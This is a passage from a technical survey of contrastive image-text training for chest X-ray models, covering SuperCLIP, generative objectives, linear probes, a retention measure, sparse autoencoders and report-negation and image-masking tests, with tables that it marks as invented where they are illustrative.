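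Recall for each finding isn't enough either, because it ignores false alarms. In the test by Kale and Bajwa, MedGemma found 95% of cases of atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), but it also reported atelectasis in about 68% of X-rays without it. The average of its recall and specificity (the share of negative cases it correctly cleared) was only 0.63.

### SuperCLIP

SuperCLIP adds a classification loss to CLIP using the words of the caption as labels, so it needs no separate labelling. Zhao and colleagues calculate the loss as follows:

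1. Split the caption into tokens. Each token $c$ in CLIP's vocabulary of about 49,000 gets label $y_c = 1$ if it occurs in the caption and 0 otherwise.
2. Give rarer tokens more weight. If $|D|$ is the number of captions and $\text{df}(c)$ is the number that contain the token, its weight is

$$w_c = \log\frac{|D|}{1+\text{df}(c)}$$

3. Scale the weighted labels to sum to 1, so that $\hat y_c = w_c y_c / \sum_{c'} w_{c'}y_{c'}$.
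4. Average the image encoder's features and pass them through one linear layer, which gives a score $x_c$ for each token.
5. Add the cross-entropy between the labels and the predicted distribution to the ordinary contrastive loss:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{CLIP}} - \sum_c \hat y_c \log\frac{e^{x_c}}{\sum_{c'} e^{x_{c'}}}$$

The gradient for each score is again the prediction minus the label, and it doesn't depend on the other pairs in the batch, which helps with rare details. In 10 million web captions, Zhao and colleagues found 333 with both "man" and "newspaper", but only six that also mentioned whether the man was real or a statue. At that rate, with 16,000 pairs per batch, about one batch in a hundred would contain such a caption, so the contrastive loss would almost never compare a statue holding a newspaper with a real man holding one. But the classification loss rewards the model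 for predicting "statue" every time the word appears in a caption.

Unlike binary cross-entropy, this loss requires the tokens' probabilities to sum to 1, so each word gets a smaller target in a longer caption. The weighting partly compensates by giving rarer words more weight. If 1.8% of reports contained "nodule" and 18% contained "line", their weights would be 4.0 and 1.7. In an ablation, the weighting raised ImageNet accuracy from 44.8% to 47.1%.

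The gains over CLIP depended on the amount of training. The table shows zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet (%):

| Image encoder | Training pairs seen | CLIP | SuperCLIP | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 512 million | 60.5 | 63.5 | 3.0 |
| Larger | 512 million | 66.1 | 70.1 | 4.0 |
| Larger | 12.8 billion | 79.0 | 80.0 | 1.0 |

The gain was smaller after longer training, which suggests that the extra loss partly helps the model learn sooner what CLIP would learn anyway. For the smaller model, the linear-probe gain was 1.5 points, half the zero-shot gain. So the image features improved, but some of the zero-shot gain may come from a better match with the text.

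Zhao and colleagues also examined which words the models match most strongly to images. For each of 992 words in COCO's captions, they averaged the word's similarity to the images whose captions contain it. CLIP's highest-ranking words included "zebras", "giraffes" and "kites", while SuperCLIP's included "brushing", "sleeping" and "beside". The standard deviation of the similarities was 0.034 for CLIP and 0.021 for SuperCLIP, so SuperCLIP matches words to images more evenly.

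This is weak evidence that SuperCLIP recognises more details. The analysis doesn't include images without the word, so a word could rank highly because it is similar to every image. Some action words, including "skiing" and "jump", also rank near the bottom for SuperCLIP.

Replacing the original web captions with long, detailed ones lowered CLIP's text-to-image Recall@1 on COCO from 29.0% to 23.6%, but SuperCLIP's only from 31.3% to 30.6%. The classification loss evidently let the model use text that the contrastive loss alone handled badly. SuperCLIP's average zero-shot accuracy over 38 datasets still fell from 44.5% to 31.4%, while CLIP's fell from 43.4% to 27.8%. Using short captions for the contrastive loss and long ones for the classification loss worked best, raising SuperCLIP's average to 45.1%.

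SuperCLIP's labels record which words occur in a text but not how they fit together. This is rarely a problem with web captions, but it would be if the method were applied directly to radiology reports. "There is no pleural effusion" would give the token "effusion" a positive label, and the encoder would learn to predict it for X-rays without an effusion. A radiology version would need labels for whole statements, such as the findings that a labelling program extracts.

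### Predicting the report piece by piece

A model can also learn from a report by generating it one token at a time. The loss then has a separate term for each token:

$$L = -\sum_t \log P(w_t \mid w_{<t}, \text{image})$$

Here $w_t$ is the next token and $w_{<t}$ the tokens before it. A sentence about a nodule contributes to this loss even if the rest of the report is enough to identify the patient. But the model can predict many words from the preceding text. After "there is no pleural", it doesn't need the X-ray to predict "effusion". Using the image lowers the loss only at the few points where the wording depends on what the image shows.

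In *Does Vision-Language Pretraining Granularity Matter?*, Musinguzi, Katumba and Mitra (2026) compared nine training objectives using the same image encoder and the same 100,000 X-ray studies from MIMIC-CXR. Four of them matter most here. Two are global objectives, which match or generate whole reports, and two are local objectives, which match or generate phrases about marked regions of the X-ray. A fifth also matches whole reports but makes a separate yes/no prediction for each image-report pair. The other four combine a local objective with a global one.

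After training, Musinguzi and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new output layer or decoder for each task. The classification column shows the mean AUC over 14 findings, multiplied by 100. The detection column measures how well the model finds and outlines abnormalities, and the last column measures how well the clinical content of generated reports agrees with the real ones (both in percent):

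| Training objective | Classification | Detection | Report content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match whole reports | 65.3 | 2.69 | 15.35 |
| Match whole reports, yes/no for each pair | 65.0 | 5.02 | 15.22 |
| Generate whole reports | 64.5 | 3.82 | 16.24 |
| Match phrases to regions | 63.5 | 6.56 | 16.24 |
| Generate phrases and regions | below 63.5 | 5.64 | 16.34 |

Training models to generate reports did not help classification, but it produced better features than whole-report matching for detection and for writing new reports. This suggests that the features kept some information that a simple classifier couldn't use. Matching phrases to regions helped detection most, but it requires marked regions as well as reports. Combinations that included whole-report matching gave the best classification results. As with SuperCLIP, learning from smaller pieces of text worked best when added to whole-text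 matching.

All the AUCs are low, perhaps because the encoders started from random weights and were trained on relatively few X-rays. Differences of one or two points between weak encoders may not hold for stronger ones, and a mean over 14 findings can't show whether generation helped with any particular one.

Prabhu, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *Med-AR*, report more favourable results for generation. They trained image encoders on 1.4 million X-rays by generating text, using language decoders with 2 billion or 8 billion parameters. Their baseline had the same type of image encoder but learned by matching, with graded labels that allow for shared findings. They then fine-tuned every encoder as a classifier and grouped the findings into common, medium and rare by number of training examples.

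On MIMIC-CXR, the version with the larger decoder raised the mean AUC from 0.876 to 0.892 for common findings and from 0.873 to 0.897 for rare ones. Average precision for rare findings rose from 0.103 to 0.144. On CheXpert, the gain in AUC was also larger for rare findings, but on PadChest it was about equal for common and rare ones. The version with the smaller decoder did best on PadChest and was worse than the baseline on CheXpert. On the researchers' own hospital data, both versions had slightly higher AUCs than the baseline, but lower average precision for rare findings (0.164 and 0.169, compared with 0.190).

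Prabhu and colleagues say these results don't isolate the effect of generating text. Their models also learned from structured versions of the reports and from boxes that experts drew around about 20 kinds of finding, including nodules. Those boxes alone could explain better results on small findings. The structured reports also introduced errors, because the program that wrote them recorded unmentioned findings as absent. Finally, because fine-tuning used roughly 140,000 to 150,000 labelled X-rays for each public dataset, an encoder could relearn findings it had neglected in the original training.

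Musinguzi and colleagues kept the X-rays the same and didn't fine-tune the encoders, so their comparison is better evidence about the effect of the training objective. It suggests that generating whole reports isn't enough to make findings easier to classify, and that Med-AR's advantage may come as much from its additional labels as from predicting text piece by piece.

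## Measuring what the image encoder has kept

Most of the results so far are averages over many findings, so they can't show whether a particular encoder has learned to recognise nodules. A test for a single finding takes six steps:

1. Run a program over the reports that records the finding as present, absent, uncertain or not mentioned.
2. Check a sample of the program's output by hand.
3. Train a supervised baseline on these labels, using the same images and backbone as the contrastive model.
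4. Freeze the contrastive model's image encoder and train two linear probes, one on its output before the projection layer and one on the vector $v$ after it.
5. Train the same kind of probe on an untrained encoder.
6. Calculate the zero-shot score, and compare all the AUCs on the same X-rays, from patients who appear in none of the training data.

### Labels from reports

Extraction now takes little compute. Gao and colleagues parsed 120,000 reports on one GPU in about an hour and a half with MedGemma, and in under half an hour with CheXbert. The rules for borderline wording need more care. They instructed MedGemma to record a negated finding as absent, to keep a "stable" finding as present, and to apply a broad statement such as "lungs are clear" only to findings in the lungs. In their X-ray labels, they count an uncertain finding as absent. A test on nodules should instead leave out reports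 that mention a "possible nodule", since some of those patients have one.

If 2% of patients have a nodule, a random sample of 200 reports would include only about four patients with one. Checking 100 reports that the program marked positive and 100 that it marked negative is better. False alarms are the main danger with a rare finding. Suppose the program catches 90% of nodules and wrongly marks 1% of the other reports as positive. In 1,000 reports with 20 nodules, it marks 18 correctly and about 10 wrongly, so about 35% of its positives are false.

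If the errors have nothing to do with what the X-ray looks like, they shrink every AUC towards 0.5 by the same factor:

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{measured}} - 0.5 = (1-a-b)\,(\text{AUC}_{\text{true}} - 0.5)$$

Here $a$ is the share of wrong labels among the positives and $b$ the share among the negatives. In the example, a true AUC of 0.87 would be measured as 0.74. The formula doesn't cover errors that depend on the image, such as a tendency to miss the faintest nodules. Checking the reports won't reveal nodules that the original radiologist never wrote down, so a radiologist should also look at some of the images.

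### What each comparison rules out

| Result | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| The supervised baseline is well above 0.5 | The images don't show the finding, or the labels are useless |
| The probe does much better on the trained encoder than on the untrained one | The probe relies on something that any network of this design passes on |
| The probe before the projection does as well as the baseline | The encoder has failed to learn the finding |
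| The probe after the projection does as well as the one before it | The projection layer discards the finding |
| The zero-shot score is as high as the probe after the projection | The finding doesn't line up with the text, or the prompt is bad |

The last three scores have a natural order. Ranking X-rays by their zero-shot probability of a nodule is the same as ranking them by

$$s_+ - s_- = \frac{v\cdot(u_+ - u_-)}{\tau}$$

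where $u_+$ and $u_-$ are the vectors for "nodule" and "no nodule". The zero-shot score is therefore a linear classifier on $v$ whose weights come from the text encoder instead of from labels. A well-trained probe on $v$ should do at least as well. If the projection is linear, as in CLIP, a probe before it should in turn do at least as well as a probe after it, apart from small effects of scaling $v$ to length 1. A large drop from one score to the next shows where the finding is lost.

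The untrained encoder is necessary because 0.5 is often too low a baseline. Robinson and colleagues found that a probe could already read colour well from an encoder with random weights. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) found that features from an untrained encoder identified anatomy in medical scans with an AUC of 0.61 to 0.65. For a model that starts from pretrained weights, as CheXzero does, it is also useful to probe the encoder with those starting weights. If the probe did better before radiology training than after it, the training removed some of the information being probed.

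The baseline should differ from the contrastive model as little as possible. Gao and colleagues kept the images, backbone, image alterations, optimizer and schedule the same, and replaced only the projection layer with a classification layer. The probe should also train on the same labelled images as the baseline. Otherwise a low probe score might only mean that the probe had fewer labels to learn from.

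### A retention measure

To compare findings of different difficulty, one can divide the model's margin over chance by the baseline's:

$$\text{Retention} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{model}} - 0.5}{\text{AUC}_{\text{baseline}} - 0.5}$$

This is an illustrative measure, not an established one. A value of 1 means that the model does as well as the supervised baseline, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. The numbers in this table are invented:

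| Finding | Score | Baseline AUC | Model AUC | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | Probe | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Nodule | Probe | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| Fracture | Probe | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Fracture | Zero-shot | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| Pleural thickening | Probe | 0.53 | 0.52 | No verdict |

The encoder has learned almost as much as the baseline about enlarged hearts but only a quarter as much about nodules. It encodes fractures, but the model doesn't match them to text. Retention can't be judged for pleural thickening because the baseline is barely above chance, so a change of 0.01 in the probe's AUC would change retention by 0.33.

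CheXzero's zero-shot retention for pneumothorax on PadChest is 0.71, but this isn't a fair test of neglect because CheXzero differs from the supervised model in the ways noted earlier.

Random extraction errors in the test labels hardly affect retention, because the factor $1-a-b$ cancels from the numerator and denominator. The choice of 0.5 as the zero point matters more. If an untrained encoder scores 0.55 on nodules, the trained encoder's 0.56 reflects almost no learning. Using 0.55 as the zero point lowers retention from 0.25 to 0.05.

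### Probes that read a correlated finding

In the earlier example of hearts and effusions, an encoder that detected only enlarged hearts reached an AUC of 0.75 for effusion. If the baseline reached 0.90, the retention would be 0.63, even though the encoder had learned nothing about effusions.

The remedy is to test within strata, comparing X-rays with and without an effusion first among patients with an enlarged heart and then among patients without one. An encoder that detects only whether the heart is enlarged drops to 0.5 in both groups. The baseline should be tested the same way, since it can also rely on heart size. Similarly, pneumothorax can be tested separately in patients with and without a chest drain.

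Stratifying by many variables leaves too few cases in each group. Four yes/no variables make 16 groups, so 200 nodules would leave an average of 12.5 per group. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a study of language models, uses an alternative. Its probes predict whether transplanting one of a model's internal states will succeed. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. As a control, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained new probes on them. The real probes beat the control probes in all 50 comparisons, with an average difference in AUC of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

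For effusions, one would shuffle the labels among the X-rays that show an enlarged heart, and separately among those that don't. This keeps the link between enlarged hearts and effusion labels but breaks any other link between the labels and the image. The encoder that detects only enlarged hearts would score 0.75 on both the real and the shuffled labels, so the difference would be zero.

### Probe capacity and control tasks

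A powerful probe can also score well by learning the task itself instead of reading the answer from the embedding. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a check for this in language models. A control task gives each distinct word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. The embedding shouldn't contain these labels, so the probe can get them right only by memorizing them. The probe's **selectivity** is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On part-of-speech labelling, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy, which is a good reason to start with a linear probe.

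X-rays need a different control task from words. A probe can learn a random label for each word because the same words recur in the test set, but every test X-ray is new. One could instead give each combination of scanner and view a random label. If a probe predicts these labels well, the embedding records where the image came from. A probe trained to predict nodules could then use that information if nodules are more common in one hospital than another.

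Control tasks can also mislead. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one kind of probe reached 74.48% accuracy on random labels, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a representation can't contain information about random labels. If an embedding identifies the word, a probe can easily learn any fixed label for that word. A high control score can therefore reflect the embedding as well as the probe.

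When a linear probe scores near 0.5, the embedding may still hold the finding in a form that the probe can't read. Xue and colleagues call a feature collapsed when no linear classifier on the embeddings can beat chance, a weaker condition than suppression in the strict sense. A small neural network can serve as a second probe if it does better on the trained encoder than on the untrained one. For matching, the linear result on $v$ matters most, because the score is a dot product and can't use a finding that only a nonlinear probe can read.

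### Few positive cases and weak baselines

Estimates for rare findings have wide margins of error. With 20 nodules among 1,000 test X-rays, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of 0.43 to 0.69 for the probe's AUC of 0.56, and 0.61 to 0.87 for the baseline's 0.74. If the two errors are independent, the retention of 0.25 could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.8. With 200 nodules among 10,000 X-rays, the range narrows to about 0.07 to 0.43. Because both models are tested on the same X-rays, it is better to resample the patients many times and recalculate both AUCs each time.

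Even averages over many findings are uncertain. In Gao and colleagues' CT experiment, standard training on full reports gave a mean AUC over 30 findings with a 95% interval of 0.664 to 0.695. Intervals for most individual findings are probably wider.

The probe also needs enough positive cases to train on. A probe with several hundred weights trained on only 20 nodules may fail even if the embedding separates nodules well. Retraining the probe on half of the labels gives a rough check. If it scores clearly better with the full set than with half, more labels would probably raise the score further, and a low score isn't yet evidence of neglect.

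A weak baseline makes retention look too high. If a better classifier reached 0.85 on nodules instead of 0.74, the probe's 0.56 would give a retention of 0.17 instead of 0.25. Supervised classifiers miss rare findings too, and a contrastive model can even beat them, as the corrected sentence model did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. To strengthen the baseline, one could train a separate classifier for nodules or give nodule-positive cases more weight. A larger model with sharper images would set a higher standard, but it would show what the X-rays contain, whereas the ordinary baseline estimates what this encoder could have learned from the images it received.

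### Usable information

AUC depends only on how a probe ranks the X-rays. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) offers an alternative that also takes the probabilities into account. It first fixes a family $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. The uncertainty that remains about a label $Y$ given an embedding $Z$ is the lowest average loss that any of them can reach:

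$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid Z) = \min_{f\in\mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f(Y\mid Z)\right]$$

The usable information is the amount by which the embedding reduces the uncertainty:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z\to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid Z)$$

where $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the uncertainty for a predictor that ignores the embedding. For a nodule present in 2% of X-rays, that is 0.141 bits. If the supervised baseline lowers the uncertainty to 0.110 bits and the probe lowers it to 0.135, they provide 0.031 and 0.006 bits. By this measure, the probe gets about a fifth as much from the encoder as the baseline gets from the image.

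If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information, but the two can differ for a smaller $\mathcal{V}$. For example, an intercepted encrypted message has high mutual information with the enemy's plans but is useless without the key. Similarly, the pixels of an X-ray contain everything an encoder could learn from it about a nodule, but a linear probe on the pixels would find very little of it. An encoder can't add mutual information, but it can make information more usable. A poor probe result may therefore mean that the encoder kept the information about the nodule without making it readable to the probe.

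The same framework can handle correlated findings. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version, which measures what an embedding adds beyond another variable. If an encoder detects only enlarged hearts, its embedding adds nothing about effusions when the predictor is also given heart size.

*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) also describes a version for single cases. A predictor that ignores the image gives a patient with a nodule a 2% chance of having one. If the probe raises this to 10%, the image has contributed $\log_2(0.10/0.02) \approx 2.3$ bits. If the probe lowers it to 1%, the contribution is −1 bit, meaning the prediction is worse than the one made without the image. Sorting the nodules by this value shows which ones the encoder misses, such as those behind the heart.

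Usable information also has drawbacks. It depends on how common the finding is, and a probe with badly calibrated probabilities gets a low value even if it ranks X-rays well. Zero-shot probabilities need rescaling first, because the model's temperature suits matching whole texts, not detecting a nodule.

### Measuring throughout training

One measurement at the end of training can't distinguish a finding that the encoder never learned from one that it learned and later lost, like the subclasses in Xue and colleagues' experiments. Repeating the probes and the zero-shot test on checkpoints saved during training can separate the two cases. If both scores for nodules stay low throughout, the encoder never learned them. If both rise and then fall, it learned them and lost them. If only the zero-shot score falls, the encoder still has the finding, but its match with the text has deteriorated. The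 rise-then-fall curve in radiology training plots average zero-shot scores, so it doesn't show whether the encoder lost the findings or only their match with the text.

The highest point on a noisy curve is partly luck, and the curve is much noisier for a rare finding, so it is safer to choose the peak on a validation set and measure the fall on separate test X-rays. Gao and colleagues describe their own peaks on MIMIC-CXR as a diagnostic, not as a rule for choosing a model.

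### Sparse autoencoders when no list of findings exists

All these tests need a list of findings. A sparse autoencoder can suggest candidates without one. It is a small network that rewrites an embedding as a combination of a few units from a much larger set. In the basic version, the activations $z$ and the reconstructed embedding $\hat x$ are

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)+b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b$$

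where $x$ is the embedding and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$, whose second term keeps most units inactive. Researchers then look at the images that activate each unit most strongly and try to name what they have in common.

*MedSAE* (Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues, 2025) applied this to MedCLIP's embeddings of chest X-rays from CheXpert, using an autoencoder to expand each embedding's 512 numbers into 8,192 units. MedGemma named the units from their most activating images, then tried to use each name to pick out activating images from a balanced set, where guessing would be right half the time. It was right more than 70% of the time for 21 different names from the autoencoder, compared with two from the raw embedding. The autoencoder had 16 times as many units, which may explain part of the difference.

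Several of the names combine findings that often occur together, such as "Pulmonary edema with cardiomegaly" (fluid in the lungs and an enlarged heart). One is for a severe pneumothorax with "multiple lines/tubes in place". A unit like this could help reveal a shortcut, but it doesn't show whether the encoder recognises the pneumothorax itself. Nodules and fractures don't appear in any of the 21 names. About 30% of the units never became active, and no medical experts checked the names.

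Units can also be named from a fixed vocabulary, as in *MedConcept* (2026), which draws candidate terms from a large medical dictionary, gives each unit the term whose text embedding is most similar, and scores the results against reports. Every unit gets a name, even if no term fits well. The method also relies on the match between images and text, so it could mislabel a finding that the encoder has learned but doesn't match to its name.

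Good reconstruction doesn't show that the units are meaningful. Wesp and colleagues trained autoencoders on embeddings of about 910,000 CT and MRI images. Some reconstructed an untrained encoder's embeddings about as well as those of trained encoders, but the features from the untrained encoder identified anatomy poorly. With the best trained encoder, ten units recovered 87.8% of the full embedding's AUC of 0.907. That percentage is measured from zero, so an AUC of 0.5, which is chance, would already score 55%. Measured from chance, as in the retention measure, the ten units recovered about 73%. The scans showed only normal anatomy, so the results don't show how well the units capture disease.

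Sparse autoencoders are least reliable on rare content. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial embeddings from 3,200 known features, some far more common than others. Three of the four types of autoencoder they tested recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common, while explaining about 71% of the variance. The fourth recovered 43%. On real embeddings from language models, autoencoders with some of their weights frozen at or near random values did almost as well as fully trained ones. The partly frozen autoencoders scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones, and 0.69 against 0.72 on how well individual units corresponded to known concepts. Comparison with partly frozen versions would be a useful check on any autoencoder for X-rays.

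Rare units also change from run to run. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trained five autoencoders on the same SigLIP2 embeddings of photographs and captions, changing only the random seed. On a scale where 1 means identical units, agreement between runs averaged 0.16 over all 4,096 units but 0.92 over the 512 most active. A nodule unit might therefore appear in one run but not the next.

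Papadimitriou and colleagues also found that almost every unit responds only to images or only to text. To connect the two kinds, they look for pairs of units that point in similar directions and are active together on matching images and captions. An image unit for fractures with no such partner among the text units would suggest that the model encodes fractures without matching them to text. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) instead trains CLIP itself to produce sparse features, which respond to both images and text.

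An autoencoder trained on image embeddings can only reveal content the encoder has kept, so it cannot directly show what is missing. To look for missing content, one can train another autoencoder on the text embeddings, or on the features of the supervised baseline, and check for content that has no counterpart in the image embeddings. Because rare units are so unstable, the lack of a nodule unit in one run is weak evidence of neglect, but it is a reason to label nodules and run the probes.

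## Testing which report content the match depends on

To test whether a model uses information about nodules to match an X-ray with a report, one can change a single thing in the report or the X-ray and measure how the similarity changes. If the match depends on the nodule, editing the report to rule out a nodule should lower the similarity. A linear probe can't test this, because it only shows whether the image embedding contains the information.

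### Editing one finding in the report

The invented report includes the sentence "There is a small nodule in the right upper lobe." Four edits are useful:

- **Deletion:** remove the sentence.
- **Negation:** "There is no small nodule in the right upper lobe."
- **Swap:** "There is a small nodule in the left upper lobe."
- **Control:** "There is one small nodule in the right upper lobe."

Like the negation and the swap, the control changes one word and keeps the length the same, but it changes no clinical fact. Deletion needs its own control because it shortens the text, as removing sentences from web captions also does. One can add a sentence of equal length with no clinical content, such as "This report was dictated and then signed on the ward", and measure the effect of deleting it instead of the clinical sentence.

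The numbers in this example are invented:

| Edit | Fall in cosine | Fall with a control edit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The heart is not enlarged" | 0.070 | 0.009 | 0.061 |
| "no small nodule" | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.001 |
| "left upper lobe" | 0.010 | 0.011 | −0.001 |

The match depends on the heart but hardly at all on the nodule. Without the control, the fall of 0.012 would have looked like a small effect of the nodule. Whether a fall is small also depends on the temperature $\tau$. A fall of 0.070 makes the original report twice as probable as the edited one at $\tau = 0.1$, and about 1,100 times as probable at $\tau = 0.01$.

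An edit can also shift a report's similarity to every X-ray, whatever the X-ray shows. It is therefore better to repeat the test on X-rays with and without a nodule. If $u$ and $u'$ are the vectors of the original and edited reports, the fall for an image with vector $v$ is $v\cdot(u-u')$. The average fall for X-rays with a nodule, minus the average for those without, is

$$D = (\bar v_{\text{nodule}} - \bar v_{\text{no nodule}})\cdot(u-u')$$

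$D$ is close to zero if nodules hardly change the average image vector, if the edit hardly changes the text vector, or if both vectors change but in perpendicular directions. In the last case, a probe can detect the nodule from $v$ even though the nodule does not affect the match.

### Why ordinary recall misses neglect

Suppose a test set has 1,000 reports, and a model has learned 12 independent yes/no findings, each present in half of the X-rays. If it breaks ties at random, its Recall@1 is about 88.7%. If 2% of the X-rays show a nodule, learning to detect nodules perfectly raises this to only 89.2%. But if the model is given an X-ray with a nodule and has to choose between the original report and a version that negates the nodule, learning to detect nodules raises its accuracy from 50% to 100%.

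The rank of an edited report has the same weakness as recall. If the other candidates describe very different patients, the edited report may still come first. The candidate list should therefore include both the original and the edited report.

Ko and Park built a test of this kind, CXR-Align, from MIMIC-CXR and Open-I reports with at least one positive finding. A language model rewrote each report so that every sentence covered one finding. It then removed a randomly chosen positive finding, and in a second version also added a statement that the finding was absent. The model under test has to choose between the original report and one of these altered versions, so guessing would give 50%. The table shows accuracy on the MIMIC-CXR reports, along with ordinary retrieval (Recall@5). All figures are in percent, and all the models are contrastive encoders:

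| Model | Ordinary retrieval | Original or negated | Original or removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLoRIA | not reported | 50.0 | 34.4 |
| BioViL-T | 13.3 | 64.3 | 65.1 |
| CLIP trained on MIMIC-CXR | 35.5 | 75.4 | 72.4 |
| The same, plus negated reports as negatives | not reported | 97.3 | 71.7 |
| Ko and Park's full method | 38.8 | 96.5 | 80.1 |

The full method beat CLIP by only 3.3 points on ordinary retrieval but by 21.1 points on negated reports, so ordinary retrieval showed little of the difference between them. GLoRIA scored the incomplete report higher in about two thirds of cases. This may only be because it matches shorter texts better, which a length control would have tested.

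Training on negated reports raised accuracy from 75.4% to 97.3% on the first test but slightly lowered it on the second. Ko and Park suspect that the model learned to avoid unnatural negations. A useful control would add a true negation in the same style, such as "no fracture" for a patient without one. If the score fell just as much, the model would be detecting the style of the edit rather than a contradiction with the X-ray. The results also pool all findings, so they don't show which ones the models missed.

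Adding a negated option can expose failures in generative models too. *CXR-ContraBench* (2026) found that medical models could often pick the right finding from a list of positive options, but did much worse when the list also included that finding's negation.

### Queries with two findings or an exclusion

*CXR-Retrieve* tests models with short search queries instead of edited reports. It uses 5,159 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and 145 queries: 10 for a single finding, 45 of the form "A and B", and 90 of the form "A and no B". An image is correct if its labels, which a program extracted from the report, satisfy the whole query. In the main test, an image satisfies "no B" unless its report confirms B.

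All four systems are contrastive encoders. They are the original CLIP, BioMedCLIP (trained on biomedical images and text), CXR-CLIP (trained on MIMIC-CXR reports), and a version of CXR-CLIP fine-tuned on short queries. Precision is the share of the top five images that are correct. Recall here is the share of queries with at least one correct image in the top five. Both are in percent:

| Model | A: precision | A: recall | A and B: precision | A and B: recall | A and no B: precision | A and no B: recall |
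|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 24.0 | 60.0 | 2.7 | 11.1 | 15.1 | 45.6 |
| BioMedCLIP | 22.0 | 50.0 | 5.3 | 20.0 | 16.2 | 43.3 |
| CXR-CLIP | 50.0 | 100.0 | 11.1 | 33.3 | 20.0 | 54.4 |
| CXR-CLIP, fine-tuned | 48.0 | 90.0 | 19.6 | 51.1 | 42.0 | 90.0 |

CXR-CLIP had perfect recall on single findings, but half of the images it returned were wrong. Queries for two findings are harder partly because few images satisfy them. For half of the pairs, the whole collection contained fewer than 50 matching images.

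The exclusion queries failed mainly because adding "and no B" made CXR-CLIP worse at finding A. Of its top images, 20.0% correctly showed A without B, and only 2.7% showed both. So about 22.7% showed A at all, compared with 50.0% when the query named only A. Mentioning B may have pulled the query towards images that show B without A, but the published scores don't include a separate count of those.

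The query's wording also mattered. Changing it to "an image with A but without B" raised CXR-CLIP's precision from 20.0% to 25.8% but hardly changed the fine-tuned model's precision (42.0% and 41.6%).

The fine-tuning used a new loss that combines the graded labels described earlier with a penalty on similarity between contradictory pairs. Ordinary contrastive training on the same short queries reached 35.5% on exclusions, so about 70% of the gain there came from the queries rather than the new loss. For "A and B", ordinary training reached only 12.4%, and most of the gain came from the new loss.

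In a stricter test, an image counted as correct for "no B" only if its report confirmed the absence of B. Precision at five fell to 5.3% for CXR-CLIP and 8.6% for the fine-tuned model. Reports confirm an absence for only 4.7% of all labels, which left few images that could count as correct.

### When the text encoder misses the negation

A model can fail on negated reports even if its image encoder has learned the finding. Positive and negative statements share most of their words, so a text encoder can give them nearly the same vector, as Sheshappanavar (2025) notes in *The Effect of Negation on CLIP in Medical Imaging*. *Bi-MCQ* (2026) attributes the problem to contrastive training treating negation as a minor change in wording. Its method, fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions, raised the AUC on negated statements by up to 0.47 over CARZero, a zero-shot chest X-ray model. Since an AUC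 can't exceed 1, CARZero must have scored at most 0.53 in that case, and guessing would score about 0.5.

Comparing how far the negation and the control move the text vector tests the text encoder without any images. If "no small nodule" moves the vector no further than "one small nodule", the negation test can't reveal much about the image encoder. Other edits may still work. *NAST* (2026) found that medical models do better on affirmative statements than on negated ones with the same meaning, so "The heart is normal in size" may be a better edit than "The heart is not enlarged".

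### Hiding the finding in the X-ray

On the image side, one can hide the nodule and leave the rest of the X-ray unchanged. A black box is simplest, but it looks unnatural and may change the embedding for that reason alone. Filling the area from the surrounding pixels or pasting in healthy lung looks more natural. As a control, one can hide an equal area of lung that has no nodule.

It is best to combine this with a text edit. These cosines are again invented:

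| | Original report | Nodule negated |
|---|---|---|
| Original X-ray | 0.500 | 0.488 |
| Nodule hidden | 0.470 | 0.459 |

Hiding the nodule lowers the similarity to the original report by 0.030 and to the negated report by 0.029, even though the negated report is now the better description. The original report's lead shrinks only from 0.012 to 0.011. Most of the drop in similarity comes from making the X-ray look unusual, so the 0.030 figure alone overstates how much the match depends on the nodule. If $v'$ is the vector of the edited image, the lead shrinks by $(v-v')\cdot(u-u')$, so any effect the edit has equally on both reports cancels out.

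Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, show how much the choice of control matters. They tested five generative models, two language models that received no image, and a linear probe on RAD-DINO, an image-only encoder. None of the eight systems matches images to text contrastively. For 452 yes/no questions, radiologists had marked the finding with a box. The table shows the share of correct answers (%) that changed when the researchers blacked out the box, or an equal area in a corner or at a comparable anatomical position. The last column covers a larger set of questions and shows the effect of using another patient's X-ray with the opposite label:

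| System | Marked region | Corner | Comparable position | Opposite-label X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5 | 5.6 | 15.3 | 53.5 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8 | 3.0 | 9.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5 | 9.8 | 13.5 | 48.4 |
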